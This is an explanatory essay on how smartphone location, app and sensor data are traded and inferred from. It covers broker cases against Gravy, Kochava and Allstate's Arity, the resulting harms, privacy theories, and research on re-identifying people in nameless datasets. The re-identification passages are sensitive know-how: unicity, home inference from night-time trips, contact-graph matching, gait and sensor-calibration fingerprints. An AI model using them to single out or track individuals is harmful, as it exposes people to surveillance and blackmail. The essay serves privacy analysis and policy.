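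Gravy's data can often show which building a person was in, but usually not which room. The FTC argues that they could show the room, because Gravy asked suppliers for coordinates with at least five decimal places, or about one metre. This confuses precision with accuracy, since a phone can report five decimal places and still be 20 metres off. EFF says precise location is usually accurate to about 50 metres, and sometimes to three metres.

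Gravy sorted phones into more than 1,100 audience segments, based on the places and events they visited and on other information. Some segments concerned health, such as expectant parents who attended birthing classes. Others concerned politics, such as "Likely Republican Voter", or employment. One product let customers submit an advertising ID and get back every segment attached to it, and the FTC's example of the results includes "Blue Collar Worker". Gravy claimed to have put over 250 million IDs in at least one segment.

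The complaint doesn't explain how Gravy decided who was a blue-collar worker, or how often it was right. A visit only shows where a phone was, though Gravy called its location data "deterministic". For one customer, it tracked phones at post offices and at veterans' hospitals and offices in four states, and recorded 306,648 IDs in one day. Such a list mixes postal workers and doctors with patients and people buying stamps, unless someone also looks at how long and how often each phone was there.

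Longer tracking can reveal a person's home and workplace without a classifier. Venntel told potential customers that it had followed one "VIP Device" for 90 days and identified where its owner slept, where the owner worked and which other US government buildings the owner visited.

Much of the complaint concerns consent. Gravy asked suppliers for samples of the notices they showed people, but kept buying from those that refused. One supplier's app asked for location with "Let's get you some cash" and promised nearby offers, without mentioning brokers or government customers. Another supplier had consent to pass data to named companies, and Gravy used the data even though it knew it wasn't one of them.

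The FTC charged both companies with unfairly selling sensitive location data and with collecting data without checking consent. It charged Gravy separately with selling sensitive inferences, giving medical conditions, political activities and religious beliefs as examples. Occupation was not among these examples, although the complaint describes employment segments.

The FTC's (2025) order, finalised in January, bars the companies from selling, disclosing or using sensitive location data, with limited exceptions for national security and law enforcement. The FTC lists medical facilities, religious organisations, union offices, schools and military installations among the sensitive places. The list covers places where nurses and soldiers work, but not ordinary offices or factories. The companies also had to delete their historic location data unless they removed the identifying or sensitive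 details or had the phone owners' consent.

By then a hacker had already copied some of the files. Gravy's parent company, Unacast, told Norway's data protection authority that the hacker had used a stolen access key to enter its cloud storage and had contacted the company on 4 January, according to The Record's *Major location data broker reports hack to Norwegian authorities*. Unacast confirmed only that the hacker had obtained some files. The hackers claimed to have 17 terabytes and posted three samples on a Russian forum, according to Malwarebytes' *Massive breach at location data seller*. The leaked sample contained over 30 million location points, including some at the White House and military bases, according to Biometric Update.

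A researcher found the names of 3,455 apps in the samples, including games, the dating apps Tinder and Grindr, and religious and pregnancy apps. Many developers told journalists they had never heard of Gravy or had no dealings with it. This is plausible if the data came from ad auctions, since a developer who adds an advertising SDK doesn't see who receives the bid requests. An order to delete data doesn't affect the hackers' copy.

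### Operators, employers and researchers

A mobile operator can collect data on a phone's location and use without an app or a permission. To connect calls, it has to know which cell tower the phone is using, and it keeps records for billing. Sundsøy and colleagues used records of this kind to guess professions. The largest US operators also sold access to customers' locations through intermediaries until around 2019, when they stopped after public criticism.

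Employers can install management software on phones the company owns. This software can usually list the installed apps and add new ones, and in some setups it can locate the phone. On an employee's own Android phone, a work profile separates the employer's apps from the personal ones, and the employer's software can't see the personal side. Employers already know what they hired someone to do, so they would learn more from signs of a second job, a job interview or an illness.

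Researchers hold the most detailed logs, including motion and noise over several weeks. Some share them so that others can check or build on their work. Anyone can download the University of California's teaching dataset, and the Nokia competition's organisers gave outside teams more than a year of phone logs. The volunteers whose phones were logged agreed to take part in research, but someone who obtains a copy of the data could use it to train a classifier that infers other people's traits.

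### What is on the market

Gravy sold location, times, advertising IDs, IP addresses and app names. The complaint doesn't list motion or noise readings, and the standard bid request has no field for them. Some companies, such as insurers that base car premiums on how people drive, collect motion data for their own use. Otherwise, raw motion and noise data seem to stay mostly with the apps and researchers that collected them.

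WorkR's results are therefore a poor guide to what a broker can infer, because nearly all of its accuracy came from physical features such as motion. App use helped much less, and a broker sees only the apps that send it data and doesn't see the share of time spent in each. Malmi and Weber's lists of app names are closer to what brokers have, but a broker may see only a few of the apps a person uses.

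Brokers do have one advantage over WorkR, because they have the coordinates of the places a person visited, while WorkR used only the number of places. The address of a firefighter's or teacher's workplace probably reveals more about their occupation than any accelerometer data.

Which data are traded could change quickly. An SDK in an open app can already read the accelerometer without a permission prompt, and neither Android nor iOS stops it from uploading the readings. Researchers could measure how often SDKs do this by recording app traffic, as EFF did, and looking for motion data as well as coordinates.

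## What harm can a correct or a mistaken guess do?

People have lost a job, come under suspicion or become easier to spy on because someone worked out where their phones had been. Nearly all the documented cases of harm rest on location data and simple reasoning about places. There seems to be no published case of someone being harmed because a classifier like WorkR guessed their job from motion or noise.

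### Exposing people in sensitive jobs

In November 2017 Strava, an app for runners and cyclists, published a world map of its users' combined routes, without their names. Few local people in Afghanistan or Syria used the app, so many of the bright lines there came from foreign soldiers jogging around their bases. Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed this out in January 2018. The map showed the outlines of bases and some routes between them, and people could identify some runners by name from Strava's separate leaderboards. In 2024 the newspaper Le Monde used bodyguards' public Strava profiles to trace the movements of the French, American and Russian presidents.

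Those soldiers and bodyguards chose to record their runs, but advertising data also expose people who have never opened a fitness app. For the *Databroker Files*, the German news site netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster BR obtained a broker's dataset with identifiers from up to 11 million devices in Germany. The reporters and their partners later got free samples covering Belgium, the newest from July 2025, according to heise online's *Espionage via Online Gray Market*. They found 264 devices in the European Commission's headquarters, 756 in the European Parliament and 543 in NATO's Brussels facilities, according to CyberInsider's *Precise locations of EU officials retrieved through data brokers*.

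These are counts of devices, some of which must have belonged to visitors, lobbyists and journalists. TechRadar's *Want to know what EU officials are up to?* reports that the Parliament's 756 devices produced only about 5,800 location points, an average of fewer than eight each, but that was enough to find phones worth following. The reporters reconstructed one senior official's commute, gym visits and office in the Commission building. The office is the least certain of these, since location data seldom identify a specific room.

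This evidence does not prove that a foreign intelligence service has used such data against an official, so that harm is foreseeable rather than documented. A spy could list the phones that spend weekdays in a ministry, find where each one stays overnight, and look for visits that could be used to blackmail its owner. The Commission tightened its guidelines for staff in response to the danger.

Some companies already sell advertising segments for people who work in the military and in national security, as Ryan and Christl (2023) found in *America's Hidden Security Crisis*, a report for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. Nobody outside the companies knows how accurate these segments are, but a spy doesn't need them to be very accurate. If half the people on a list worked in other fields, the spy would waste some time on them but could still target the other half.

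A person's known occupation can also help others pick out their phone in data without names and infer other traits from it. In July 2021 the general secretary of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops resigned just before The Pillar, a Catholic news site, reported that someone had regularly used the gay dating app Grindr on his phone. The Pillar had commercially available app data without names. It found a phone that appeared at his office, his official residence and church meetings in other cities, then examined the phone's other activity. His publicly known job helped the reporters find his phone, and it also made the discovery so damaging, since the same fact about an accountant would hardly have made the news. In 2023 The Washington Post reported that a group of Catholics in Denver had spent at least four million dollars on app data to look for other priests who used gay dating apps.

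### Advertising to people who are ill

Chris McQueen, who lives in San Diego, finished treatment for leukaemia about a year and a half ago. Ads for juice cleanses, "natural" cancer treatments and clinics in Mexico kept appearing on McQueen's phone during visits to the oncologist and monthly blood tests. Scaturro and Zenda (2026) report this in *Your Phone Knows You’re at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too*, an investigation for KFF Health News. McQueen and other patients blame data brokers, who combine phone locations with other records, infer who is ill and sell the result to companies offering unproven treatments.

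Brokers can do this, but McQueen's case doesn't show that they did. People with leukaemia also search for their symptoms, read patient forums and log in to hospital websites, any of which can attract the same ads. McQueen may also notice the ads more in a waiting room. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by taking some new phones with no search history to oncology clinics and others to libraries, then comparing the ads.

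McQueen found the ads sickening and fears that some patients will choose a fake cure over their oncologist's advice. That more serious harm is foreseeable, but Scaturro and Zenda don't describe a case of it. It depends on the guess being right, because a frightened patient is more likely to take the ad seriously than a nurse at the clinic who gets the same one.

According to the full article, republished by The Gilmer Mirror, the FTC accused Kochava, an Idaho data broker, of selling location data from hundreds of millions of devices, which buyers could use to follow people to hospitals, churches and abortion clinics. Under a May 2026 settlement, Kochava may sell sensitive location data only with consent.

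### Car insurance

Phones can also produce a guess about how dangerously someone drives. In January 2025 Texas sued the insurer Allstate and its data subsidiary, Arity, over a database said to cover more than 45 million Americans. WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025), a law firm's summary of the complaint, describes how the state thinks it worked:

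1. Arity paid app developers millions of dollars to include its SDK. It picked apps that already used location, such as the family-tracking app Life360, so that a permission prompt wouldn't make anyone suspicious.
2. The SDK recorded location, speed and movement every 15 seconds or less.
3. Arity turned the readings into trips, with start and end points, times, distance, episodes of hard braking, and whether the person had picked up or opened the phone at speed.
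4. Insurers bought the results to help set prices.

A half-hour drive produces 120 readings at one every 15 seconds, about as many as Gravy Analytics got from an average phone in a week.

The third step is the weak point, because a phone in a car records the car's braking no matter who is driving. In a separate class action in Chicago, Allstate's customers argue that the SDK couldn't reliably tell whether a person was driving, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Narrows Privacy Case Over Driver Data Collection* (2026). They say it logged passengers, and even people on a roller coaster, as drivers. Judge Jeremy Daniel ruled in March 2026 that such reports would certainly count as misleading and could easily affect an insurer's decision, according to Holland's *Allstate can’t delete class action over alleged secret app tracking* (2026). He let the claim about inaccurate reports go ahead.

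The customers have yet to prove that the data cost them anything. They say their rates rose without explanation or they lost their cover, which was enough for the case to continue. But Judge Daniel noted that they hadn't given their premiums from before and after the alleged misuse, and dismissed some of the claims that depended on higher premiums.

The Texas case has so far been about where the companies can be sued. Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025) reports that a trial judge ruled in April 2025 that Allstate's parent company and one Arity company lacked sufficient ties to the state. Judges heard Texas's appeal over the Arity company on 21 May 2026 and seemed split, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026). Allstate may also depend less on phones in future. Texas says Allstate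 has begun buying data directly from car makers, including Toyota and Mazda, according to Insurance Journal's *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data* (2025).

The Chicago customers list late-night driving among the data. A nurse who finishes work at two in the morning drives late because of her job, so an insurer that charges extra for night driving charges her more for working shifts, without ever inferring her occupation. The price may be accurate, since crashes are more frequent per mile at night, but she can't lower it by driving more carefully. There is no public information on whether any buyer of Arity's data priced night shifts this way, so this harm too is only foreseeable.

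Shops could use similar guesses to set prices. The Gilmer Mirror reports that in August 2026 the FTC warned retailers about using private consumer data to raise prices.

### What an employer might learn

Employers have reasons to look for second jobs, job interviews and union activity, and some have done so with data from sources other than smartphones. Business Insider reported in 2022 that the credit agency Equifax had dismissed 24 employees for holding second jobs, after checking records that included its own payroll database. Business Insider also reported in 2020 that the supermarket chain Whole Foods scored its stores by how likely their staff were to unionise. The scores used figures such as staff turnover and racial diversity, and applied to stores rather than individuals.

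The closest documented case with phones involves only tracking, not inference. A sales executive in California sued the money-transfer company Intermex in 2015, saying it had fired her for deleting an app that tracked her work phone day and night. The two sides settled. An employer with a log from such an app could see, without a classifier, that a phone was at a union office every Tuesday evening or at a competitor's headquarters for an afternoon.

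An employer could buy brokers' data to find out whether a worker has a second job, is interviewing elsewhere or belongs to a union. The resulting harms are foreseeable, but no public case shows an employer doing this. A regular second job would be easier to detect than a single interview. A correct guess would harm union members most, because organising often has to stay quiet until enough colleagues have joined.

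### Governments as buyers

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that police normally need a warrant to get someone's long-term location history from a phone company. Its 2026 decision in *Chatrie v. United States* reaffirmed constitutional protection for location data but avoided some harder questions, according to Law360's *How Justices Stayed Off The Geofence In Location Data Case*. Police in *Chatrie* had used a warrant to get the data from Google. Several federal agencies have taken the view that they don't need a warrant for data anyone can buy.

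The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that immigration and border agencies had bought location data from Venntel, Gravy's subsidiary. The agencies searched for phones in remote stretches of desert near the Mexican border, and the data helped identify immigrants whom agents later arrested. People familiar with the work said the data had also helped reveal a smuggling tunnel that ended in a closed fast-food restaurant in Arizona. An agency that buys location data doesn't have to explain to a judge why it suspects the people whose phones it searches. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of its agencies had broken privacy rules while using such data. One official had used the data to track coworkers for no investigative purpose.

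An agency that buys location data can also search for people by trait, rather than check where a known suspect went. It can look for phones that visit a mosque every Friday or stay at a farm during harvest. The farm search would find many undocumented workers, along with farmers, vets and legal seasonal staff.

### When the guess is wrong

A mistaken guess harms a person by leading someone to treat them as something they're not, rather than by exposing a secret. In 2020 NBC News reported on a man in Gainesville, Florida, who became a suspect in a burglary because he had cycled past the house three times in an hour. An exercise app had been using his phone's location, and police had obtained a list of nearby phones from Google. His parents spent savings on a lawyer, and the police eventually dropped him as a suspect.

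He could defend himself only because Google had told him about the request. People whom a data broker mislabels aren't told. If they are turned down for a flat, quoted a higher price or never shown a job advert, they get no explanation, and most would assume that someone else was quicker or better qualified. Even those who find the label may struggle to disprove it. They can show a payslip to refute a guess that they are unemployed, but no document would prove that they aren't looking for another job.

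For rare traits, most of the people flagged will be in this position. When Sundsøy and colleagues' classifier flags a phone's owner as unemployed, it is right less than one time in twenty. Such a poor guess may still be worth using, because the person who acts on it doesn't pay for most of its errors. Suppose that an unemployed tenant costs a landlord 10,000 dollars in unpaid rent on average, while rejecting a good applicant costs 300 dollars, the rent lost until the next one moves in. If p is the probability that an applicant is unemployed, rejecting them pays when

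p × 10,000 > (1 − p) × 300

which is true whenever p is above 2.9%. In Sundsøy and colleagues' population, 2.1% of people were unemployed, so the landlord would accept an applicant about whom nothing else is known. A flag raises the probability to 4.6%, and the landlord rejects. About 95 of every 100 people turned away like this have a job. The sums are invented, but the problem is general: the landlord's calculation leaves out what a rejection costs the applicant. It is even more lopsided for an advertiser, who loses a fraction of a cent on each person wrongly taken for a cancer patient.

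A mistaken guess does more harm when many companies buy it. If ten landlords use different methods, an applicant misjudged by one still has nine chances, but if they all buy the same label, one mistake can lead all ten to reject the applicant. The Chicago plaintiffs describe a similar situation, accusing Allstate of selling its driving data to other insurers.

The landlord could ask for a payslip. It would be more accurate than the classifier, and the applicant would know about the request and could respond to it.

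### Where does the wrong lie?

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argues that information remains subject to the norms of the setting in which people share it. A patient tells a doctor about an illness and expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer. In her theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A flow can be wrong even if every fact is true and nobody loses money.

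In the Allstate case, Fuel Rewards, one of the apps with Arity's SDK, asked for location to help people find cheap petrol, and warned that it would share the data with partners for personalised offers. Judge Daniel held that, read in the customers' favour, such warnings covered operations, marketing and advertising, but not insurance premiums. Using the data to set premiums involves the same owner, phone and coordinates as using it to find petrol, but a different recipient and different terms.

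The theory applies less easily to an inference that the company keeps to itself. If a weather app's developer works out that someone is a nurse and tells nobody, no information has passed to a new recipient. One could answer that the inference creates a new kind of information, which the nurse never agreed to share. But people draw such conclusions about each other all the time. A neighbour who sees a uniform on the washing line infers a job, and few would say the neighbour has done anything wrong.

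*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) proposes that companies should have to justify high-risk inferences before using them. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages a reputation, is hard to verify, and feeds into important decisions. The company would have to explain why its data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is statistically reliable. The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

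WorkR would fail the reliability requirement if a lender used it on new applicants, because nobody has tested it on people whose data it wasn't trained on. A classifier that is right about only one in twenty of the people it flags would fail too. But the requirement would not protect the priest, because The Pillar had an accurate record from his phone. To rely on the right, he would have to argue that the data were not an acceptable basis for inferences about him.

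Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, argues that the law should focus on how data are used and the harm and risk that result. In his view, rules that single out sensitive data don't work because almost any data can reveal something sensitive through inference. The advertising industry also prefers a use-based approach, though for other reasons. Jim Potter of 4As Health, an advertising trade group, told KFF Health News that a national law should protect people from "harmful or unexpected uses of data" without stopping businesses from providing services. F. Mario Trujillo of the Electronic Frontier Foundation traced the problem to the comprehensive collection of location data, before any use.

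The two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone can control what happens to data once they exist. An insurance regulator can inspect how an insurer sets its prices, so a rule about use could protect drivers. Foreign intelligence services and the hackers who copied Gravy's files won't obey such a rule, so harm to soldiers and officials can be prevented only before the data are sold. Solove's version can allow for this because it counts risk as well as harm, but a law that required proof of misuse would come too late to protect them.

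Not every inference wrongs the person it describes. If a phone infers that its owner is a nurse, stores the result only on the device and uses it to silence notifications on the ward, it does her no obvious harm. That would change if she couldn't turn the feature off or if the phone's maker could read the result.

### Do the benefits require guesses about individuals?

Khaokaew and colleagues give digital assistants as their reason for inferring occupation. An assistant does need information about one particular person, but it can ask its owner once and get a more accurate answer than any classifier would give. Inference is more useful for things that change by the hour, such as whether someone is in a meeting, and the phone can work those out without sending the data anywhere.

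Labour statistics need only totals. Sundsøy and colleagues wanted to map unemployment in a country where surveys are slow and expensive, and nobody reading such a map needs to know which subscribers are out of work. The researchers still have to guess about individuals on the way to the total, or at least estimate how a district's phone use relates to its unemployment. They also have to correct for the classifier's errors, because it flags about 30% of people when only 2.1% are unemployed. The standard correction is

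estimated rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the published figures, this gives (0.304 + 0.704 − 1) / (0.67 + 0.704 − 1), or about 2.1%, as it should.

The correction works only if the classifier has the same error rates everywhere. Suppose that in one district it correctly classifies 68.4% of the people who aren't unemployed, instead of 70.4%, perhaps because more of them work irregular hours. It would flag 32.3% of the district as unemployed, and the formula would put unemployment at about 7.3%, more than three times the true rate. Averaging over a large district cancels out random mistakes about individuals but not this systematic error. A statistical office would need a small survey in each type of district to check the map, and could then publish it without keeping anyone's label.

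Transport planners are in a similar position. They want to know how many people travel between two areas, when, and how fast the traffic moves. *Arity to acquire transport intelligence firm Inrix* (Sooknanan, 2026) reports that Arity agreed in October 2026 to buy most of Inrix, a traffic analysis company, to combine driving-behaviour data with transport analytics. Planners need the number of cars to decide where to put a bus lane, and a percentage to know how many trips are commutes. Neither requires a record of how an individual driver brakes. Arity's insurance business does need scores for individuals, but the benefit to planning can't justify keeping those scores, because planners don't need them.

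Advertisers say that targeting saves people time and pays for free apps and websites. Ads would still bring in some of this money without guesses about individuals, because an ad for running shoes can appear next to an article about running, but how much is disputed. An ad for a fake cancer treatment harms a person who believes it far more than it helps them by saving search time.

Guesses about individuals are easiest to justify in health care. A warning that depression is returning has to be about a particular patient, so a citywide average can't replace it. The patient can agree to the monitoring, supply labels from earlier weeks, and tell the doctor when a warning is wrong. Tests that train and evaluate a model on data from the same person suit this use, so the models may be about as accurate in practice as they are in the studies. The clinic doesn't need to infer the patient's occupation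 or give the phone log to a data broker.

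## Why does removing names not stop people being picked out?

Companies and researchers usually delete the names from phone logs, or replace them with codes, before sharing the logs. The logs still contain each owner's habits, so someone who knows a few of a person's habits can search for the record that matches them. Researchers call this linkage. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) revisits the best-known case. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney looked for William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in medical records without names. She knew his ZIP code, date of birth and sex, and found a record that matched all three and also contained information about his health.

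Phone logs without names still contain many details that can be matched to a person. Someone might know that a colleague was at a conference in Leeds on Tuesday and at a wedding in York on Saturday. If only one phone in the file was at both, it is almost certainly the colleague's. Each phone's records share a code, so finding the colleague's phone also reveals everywhere else it went.

An analyst can also start with a nameless record and work out whose it is. Kounadi and Resch (2018), in *A Geoprivacy by Design Guideline for Research Campaigns That Use Participatory Sensing*, suggest checking where a phone's trips usually end after 10 p.m., since that is probably its owner's home. They cite an experiment that estimated where people lived from at least two weeks of trips, with a median error of 60.7 metres, which leaves a handful of addresses in a street of detached houses.

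### How a crowd shrinks to one

Unicity is the share of people in a dataset whom a given number of known data points singles out. To measure it, researchers pick a few points at random from one person's record, count the records that contain all of them, and repeat this for many people:

unicity = people whose known points fit no other record / all people tested

In an invented example, a file without names covers 100,000 phones in one city. An outsider is trying to find a particular nurse in the file and knows either three places she has been or four apps she uses.

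| Place and time | Phones left | App | Phones left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, Tuesday, 7–8 a.m. | 900 | WhatsApp | 80,000 |
| Supermarket, Tuesday, 6–7 p.m. | 14 | City bus timetable | 6,400 |
| Swimming pool, Thursday, 8–9 p.m. | 1 | Hospital shift planner | 90 |
| | | Birdsong identifier | 1 |

Facts that have little to do with each other narrow the search fastest. Learning that she was also at the hospital on Wednesday morning would hardly help, because most of the other 899 people probably work there. Knowing that she has WhatsApp is almost useless because nearly everyone has it.

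High unicity doesn't mean an outsider can find people easily. In these experiments, researchers take the known points from the file itself, so the points are always correct and the person is always in the file. A real outsider has to learn those points from another source.

### Does a larger crowd hide people?

De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, measured how many people could be singled out by a few of their records in fifteen months of mobile phone data from 1.5 million people. Each record gave the hour and the antenna the phone was using. Four randomly chosen records per person were enough to single out 95% of people.

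Making the data less detailed helped only a little. De Montjoye and colleagues found that unicity, the share of people who can be singled out, falls roughly as the tenth root of the resolution. Making the data ten times coarser should therefore divide unicity by about 1.26 (10^0.1), taking it from 95% to about 75%.

Unicity also depends on how much people use their phones. According to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research Using Mobile Phone*, four points singled out nearly 75% of frequent callers in Shenzhen, and adding more points never raised the share much above 80%. Only 37% of Shenzhen's users called frequently, compared with 80% in an American dataset, so many people in the city left few points to match.

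Two places that a person visits often can be enough to identify them in data without names. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites a study in which the two antennas that a phone used most, probably near its owner's home and workplace, were enough to identify up to 35% of users. An employer knows where its employees live and work, so it could pick out some of them in such data.

Khaled El Emam, a specialist in anonymising health data, argued that such results came from small datasets. He estimated that in a dataset of about 20 million people, four points would single out only 1%. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye tested this claim in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021), using three months of phone records from one million people. Two points singled out 69% of them, three points 93% and four points 98%. Among 100,000 people,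 three points had singled out 98%, so making the dataset ten times larger lowered the share by only five percentage points.

El Emam's method assumes that everyone in the full dataset is either unique or has exactly one double. If α is the share of unique people, and a sample contains a fifth of the dataset, someone with a double has an 80% chance of looking unique in the sample, because the double is probably missing. The unicity of the sample is then

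α + 0.8 × (1 − α)

Farzanehfar and colleagues measured a two-point unicity of 86% in a sample of 200,000 of their million people. Setting the formula equal to 0.86 gives α = 0.3, so El Emam's method predicts 30% for the full million, but the measured figure was about 70%. Farzanehfar and colleagues proved that the method always gives the lowest value consistent with the sample. The real figure was higher because people who aren't unique often have many doubles, some of whom already appear in the sample.

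To extrapolate to larger populations, Farzanehfar and colleagues simulated how people move between antennas. They estimated that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people. The simulation may overstate the risk a little, because it gives about 99% for 20 million people, compared with the 98% measured for one million, and the share of people singled out can't rise as a crowd grows. When they varied the simulation's assumptions about how often people use their phones and how they divide their time among places, the lowest result for 20 million was 43%.

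They also calculated a minimum that doesn't depend on the simulation. Unicity falls more slowly as a dataset grows, so a straight line that continues the fall measured just below one million people must lie below the true curve. The line falls by about 1.3 percentage points for each additional million people. On that basis, at least 73% of people would be singled out among 20 million, and at least 22% among 60 million. The proof assumes that people move independently, which isn't true of couples who travel together, but this should make little difference across a whole country. Even 22% is far above the 5% risk that the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts.

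### Apps

The list of apps on a phone can single out its owner, even without times or places. In *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage*, Sekara, Alessandretti and colleagues (2021) examined a year of data from 3.5 million owners of Sony phones in 33 countries. They knew only which apps from Google's store each person had used each month. People used an average of 23 apps a month and 76 over the year, and 99.7% of them had a combination that nobody else in the data shared.

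An outsider who knows four of the apps on someone's phone may be able to single that person out, depending on which four they know. Four random apps were enough to single out 21.8% of people, while each person's four least popular apps were enough to single out 91.2%. Sekara and colleagues call neither case realistic. An acquaintance is more likely to notice a popular app than an obscure one, so the lower figure seems closer to what they could achieve. An advertising company whose code runs in several small apps could single out many more people.

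People were easier to single out in summer. The share who could be singled out from five random apps was 4.1 percentage points higher in June, July and August than in other months, or around 145,000 more people. Travel, weather, sport and fitness apps became more popular in those months, and business and education apps less popular. The privacy risk of a dataset may therefore depend on which months it covers.

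Country affected how many people could be picked out more than season did. The researchers drew groups of 20,000 people from each country and again assumed that an outsider knew five random apps each person used. Those apps singled out 41.2% of Finns and 66.5% of Americans. App use in the United States is more concentrated on a few very popular apps, with a longer list of apps that hardly anyone uses, so a random choice is more likely to include a rare one. These percentages aren't comparable with the 21.8%, because each person had to stand out from only 20,000 people in the same country, and the outsider knew one more app.

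### Contacts

The pattern of people's contacts can also identify them, even in a file with no place or app names. The Bluetooth file in *Interaction data from the Copenhagen Networks Study*, which anyone can download, has only four columns, which give the time, a code for each of the two phones, and the signal strength. It has nearly 5.5 million rows from 706 people.

In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022) tested whether a person's habits would still link their records across weeks if everyone were given a new code each week to protect their privacy. They used 35 weeks of call and text records from 43,606 customers of a mobile operator. An outsider with one week of a known person's records had to find the same person in records from an earlier week, where that person and all of their contacts had different codes.

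They first summarised each person's week with features such as the number of contacts and the time between calls. A neural network then turned these into a profile, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. In training, the network compared two weeks from one person with a week from someone else:

loss = max(0, distance to own other week − distance to other person's week + λ)

λ is the gap that the researchers wanted between the two distances. If λ is 0.2 and a person's two weeks are 0.5 apart, while the other person's week is 0.6 away, the loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1. Training therefore continues to adjust the network. Once the other person's week is at least 0.7 away, the loss is zero. To find someone, the outsider looks for the nearest profile.

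Using only a person's own calls and texts, the method picked the right customer 14.7% of the time, compared with about 0.002% for a random guess. If the outsider also had the records of the person's contacts, it succeeded 52.4% of the time, and the right customer was among the ten nearest 77.2% of the time. After 20 weeks the success rate was still 24.3%. The rate fell in weeks with a public holiday, when people's routines changed.

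The outsider in the 52.4% case needs to know whom the target's contacts called. A single phone's call log doesn't show this, so normally only an operator, a messaging company or an intelligence agency would have that information. The 14.7% figure is a better guide to what someone could do with a stolen log or an intrusive app.

Bluetooth contacts identified people more reliably. Creţu and colleagues tested four weeks of data from 587 students, using only each student's own log of nearby phones. They picked the right student 26.4% of the time, and the right student was among the ten closest matches 60.1% of the time. A random guess would be right 0.17% of the time. The group was small, however, and students with the same timetable may be easier or harder to tell apart than strangers in a city.

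### Movement and the sensor itself

In the experiments so far, an outsider identifies people by what they did and whom they met. Motion data can also identify people by how they move. In *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, Na, Yang and colleagues (2018) used an American health survey in which people wore an accelerometer on the hip for a week. They added up each person's movement over 20-minute periods and trained a random forest on the data from Monday to Wednesday. They then tested whether it could match the Thursday and Friday data to the right person, using 4,720 adults from the 2003–2004 survey.

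| Information used | Adults matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Activity only | 5.9% |
| Six demographic details only | 81% |
| Both | 94.9% |

The program re-identified the activity data of about 95% of adults, but it relied mostly on their age, sex, education, income, ethnicity and country of birth. The study's summary overstates how much the activity data contributed. Those six details distinguished participants well because the survey covered only a few thousand people in a huge country. Many other Americans would share the same details, so an outsider who didn't know that someone had taken part in the survey could easily pick the wrong person.

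Activity alone still matched about 280 adults, whereas random guessing would have matched about one. When Na and colleagues replaced the 20-minute totals with daily totals, the number of matches fell to 11 (0.23%). Daily step counts alone seem to identify hardly anyone, but they can help distinguish between a few people who are otherwise alike.

Raw motion data capture details such as the shape of each stride, which a program can use to recognise someone's gait. The program detects the jolt when a heel hits the ground and cuts the log into strides. It then stretches the strides to the same length and averages them into a template, which it can compare with templates from other recordings. Leg length, weight and old injuries affect the template. New shoes, a heavy bag or moving the phone from a trouser pocket to a handbag also change it, so gait is less dependable than a fingerprint.

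Even typing can identify a person, because each tap tilts and shakes the phone slightly. In *Performance Analysis of Motion-Sensor Behavior for User Authentication on Smartphones*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2016) asked 48 people to type the same three passcodes repeatedly, for a total of about 2,700 entries per person. Using only the accelerometer and gyroscope, their program rejected the phone's owner 6.85% of the time and accepted someone else 5.01% of the time.

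This is useful as a second check when someone enters the right passcode, which was the researchers' aim. Finding one person in a large file is much harder. If the same program searched for one person among a million, it would also accept about 50,000 others. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* reviews studies that matched people's data from wearable devices, and notes that all of them reported high accuracy, in some cases from short fragments. But a method that is highly accurate among a few dozen volunteers could still produce many false matches in a city.

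The sensor can identify the phone as well. No two motion chips leave the factory exactly alike, and a simple model of the error on one axis is

reading = k × true acceleration + b

In a perfect chip, the scale factor k would be 1 and the offset b would be 0. A phone might read 9.86 metres per second squared lying face up and −9.80 lying face down, when the true values are 9.81 and −9.81. Half the sum of the readings gives b = 0.03, and half their difference, divided by 9.81, gives k = 1.002. Each of the accelerometer's three axes has its own k and b, which makes six numbers, and the gyroscope and magnetometer provide more. These numbers change a little with temperature and age, but they stay the same when the advertising ID is deleted or a new code is assigned.

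In *SensorID* (2019), Jiexin Zhang, Alastair Beresford and Ian Sheret showed that iPhones could be identified from their motion sensors. They used the sensor readings to work out the correction values that the factory had stored for each phone. An app or website could do this in less than a second without asking permission. Apple then added random noise to the readings to prevent it.

A sensor's constant error can act as a fingerprint. Averaging doesn't remove this error, so even a 15-minute mean, such as WorkR used, can still contain it. The fingerprint doesn't reveal a name, but it can link a person's records in two files that use different codes. If one file contains names, anyone who is in both can be identified in the other.

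### How a job narrows the search

An occupation that a model has inferred, or that an outsider already knows, can help pick a person out of records without names. Suppose 120 adults in a district are aged 30 to 34. If one adult in 50 is a nurse, two or three of the 120 will be nurses, and one more fact will probably single out the right one. If one adult in 2,500 is a vet, the expected number of vets among the 120 is 0.05, so someone who knows of a vet of that age in the district can be about 95% sure that there isn't another.

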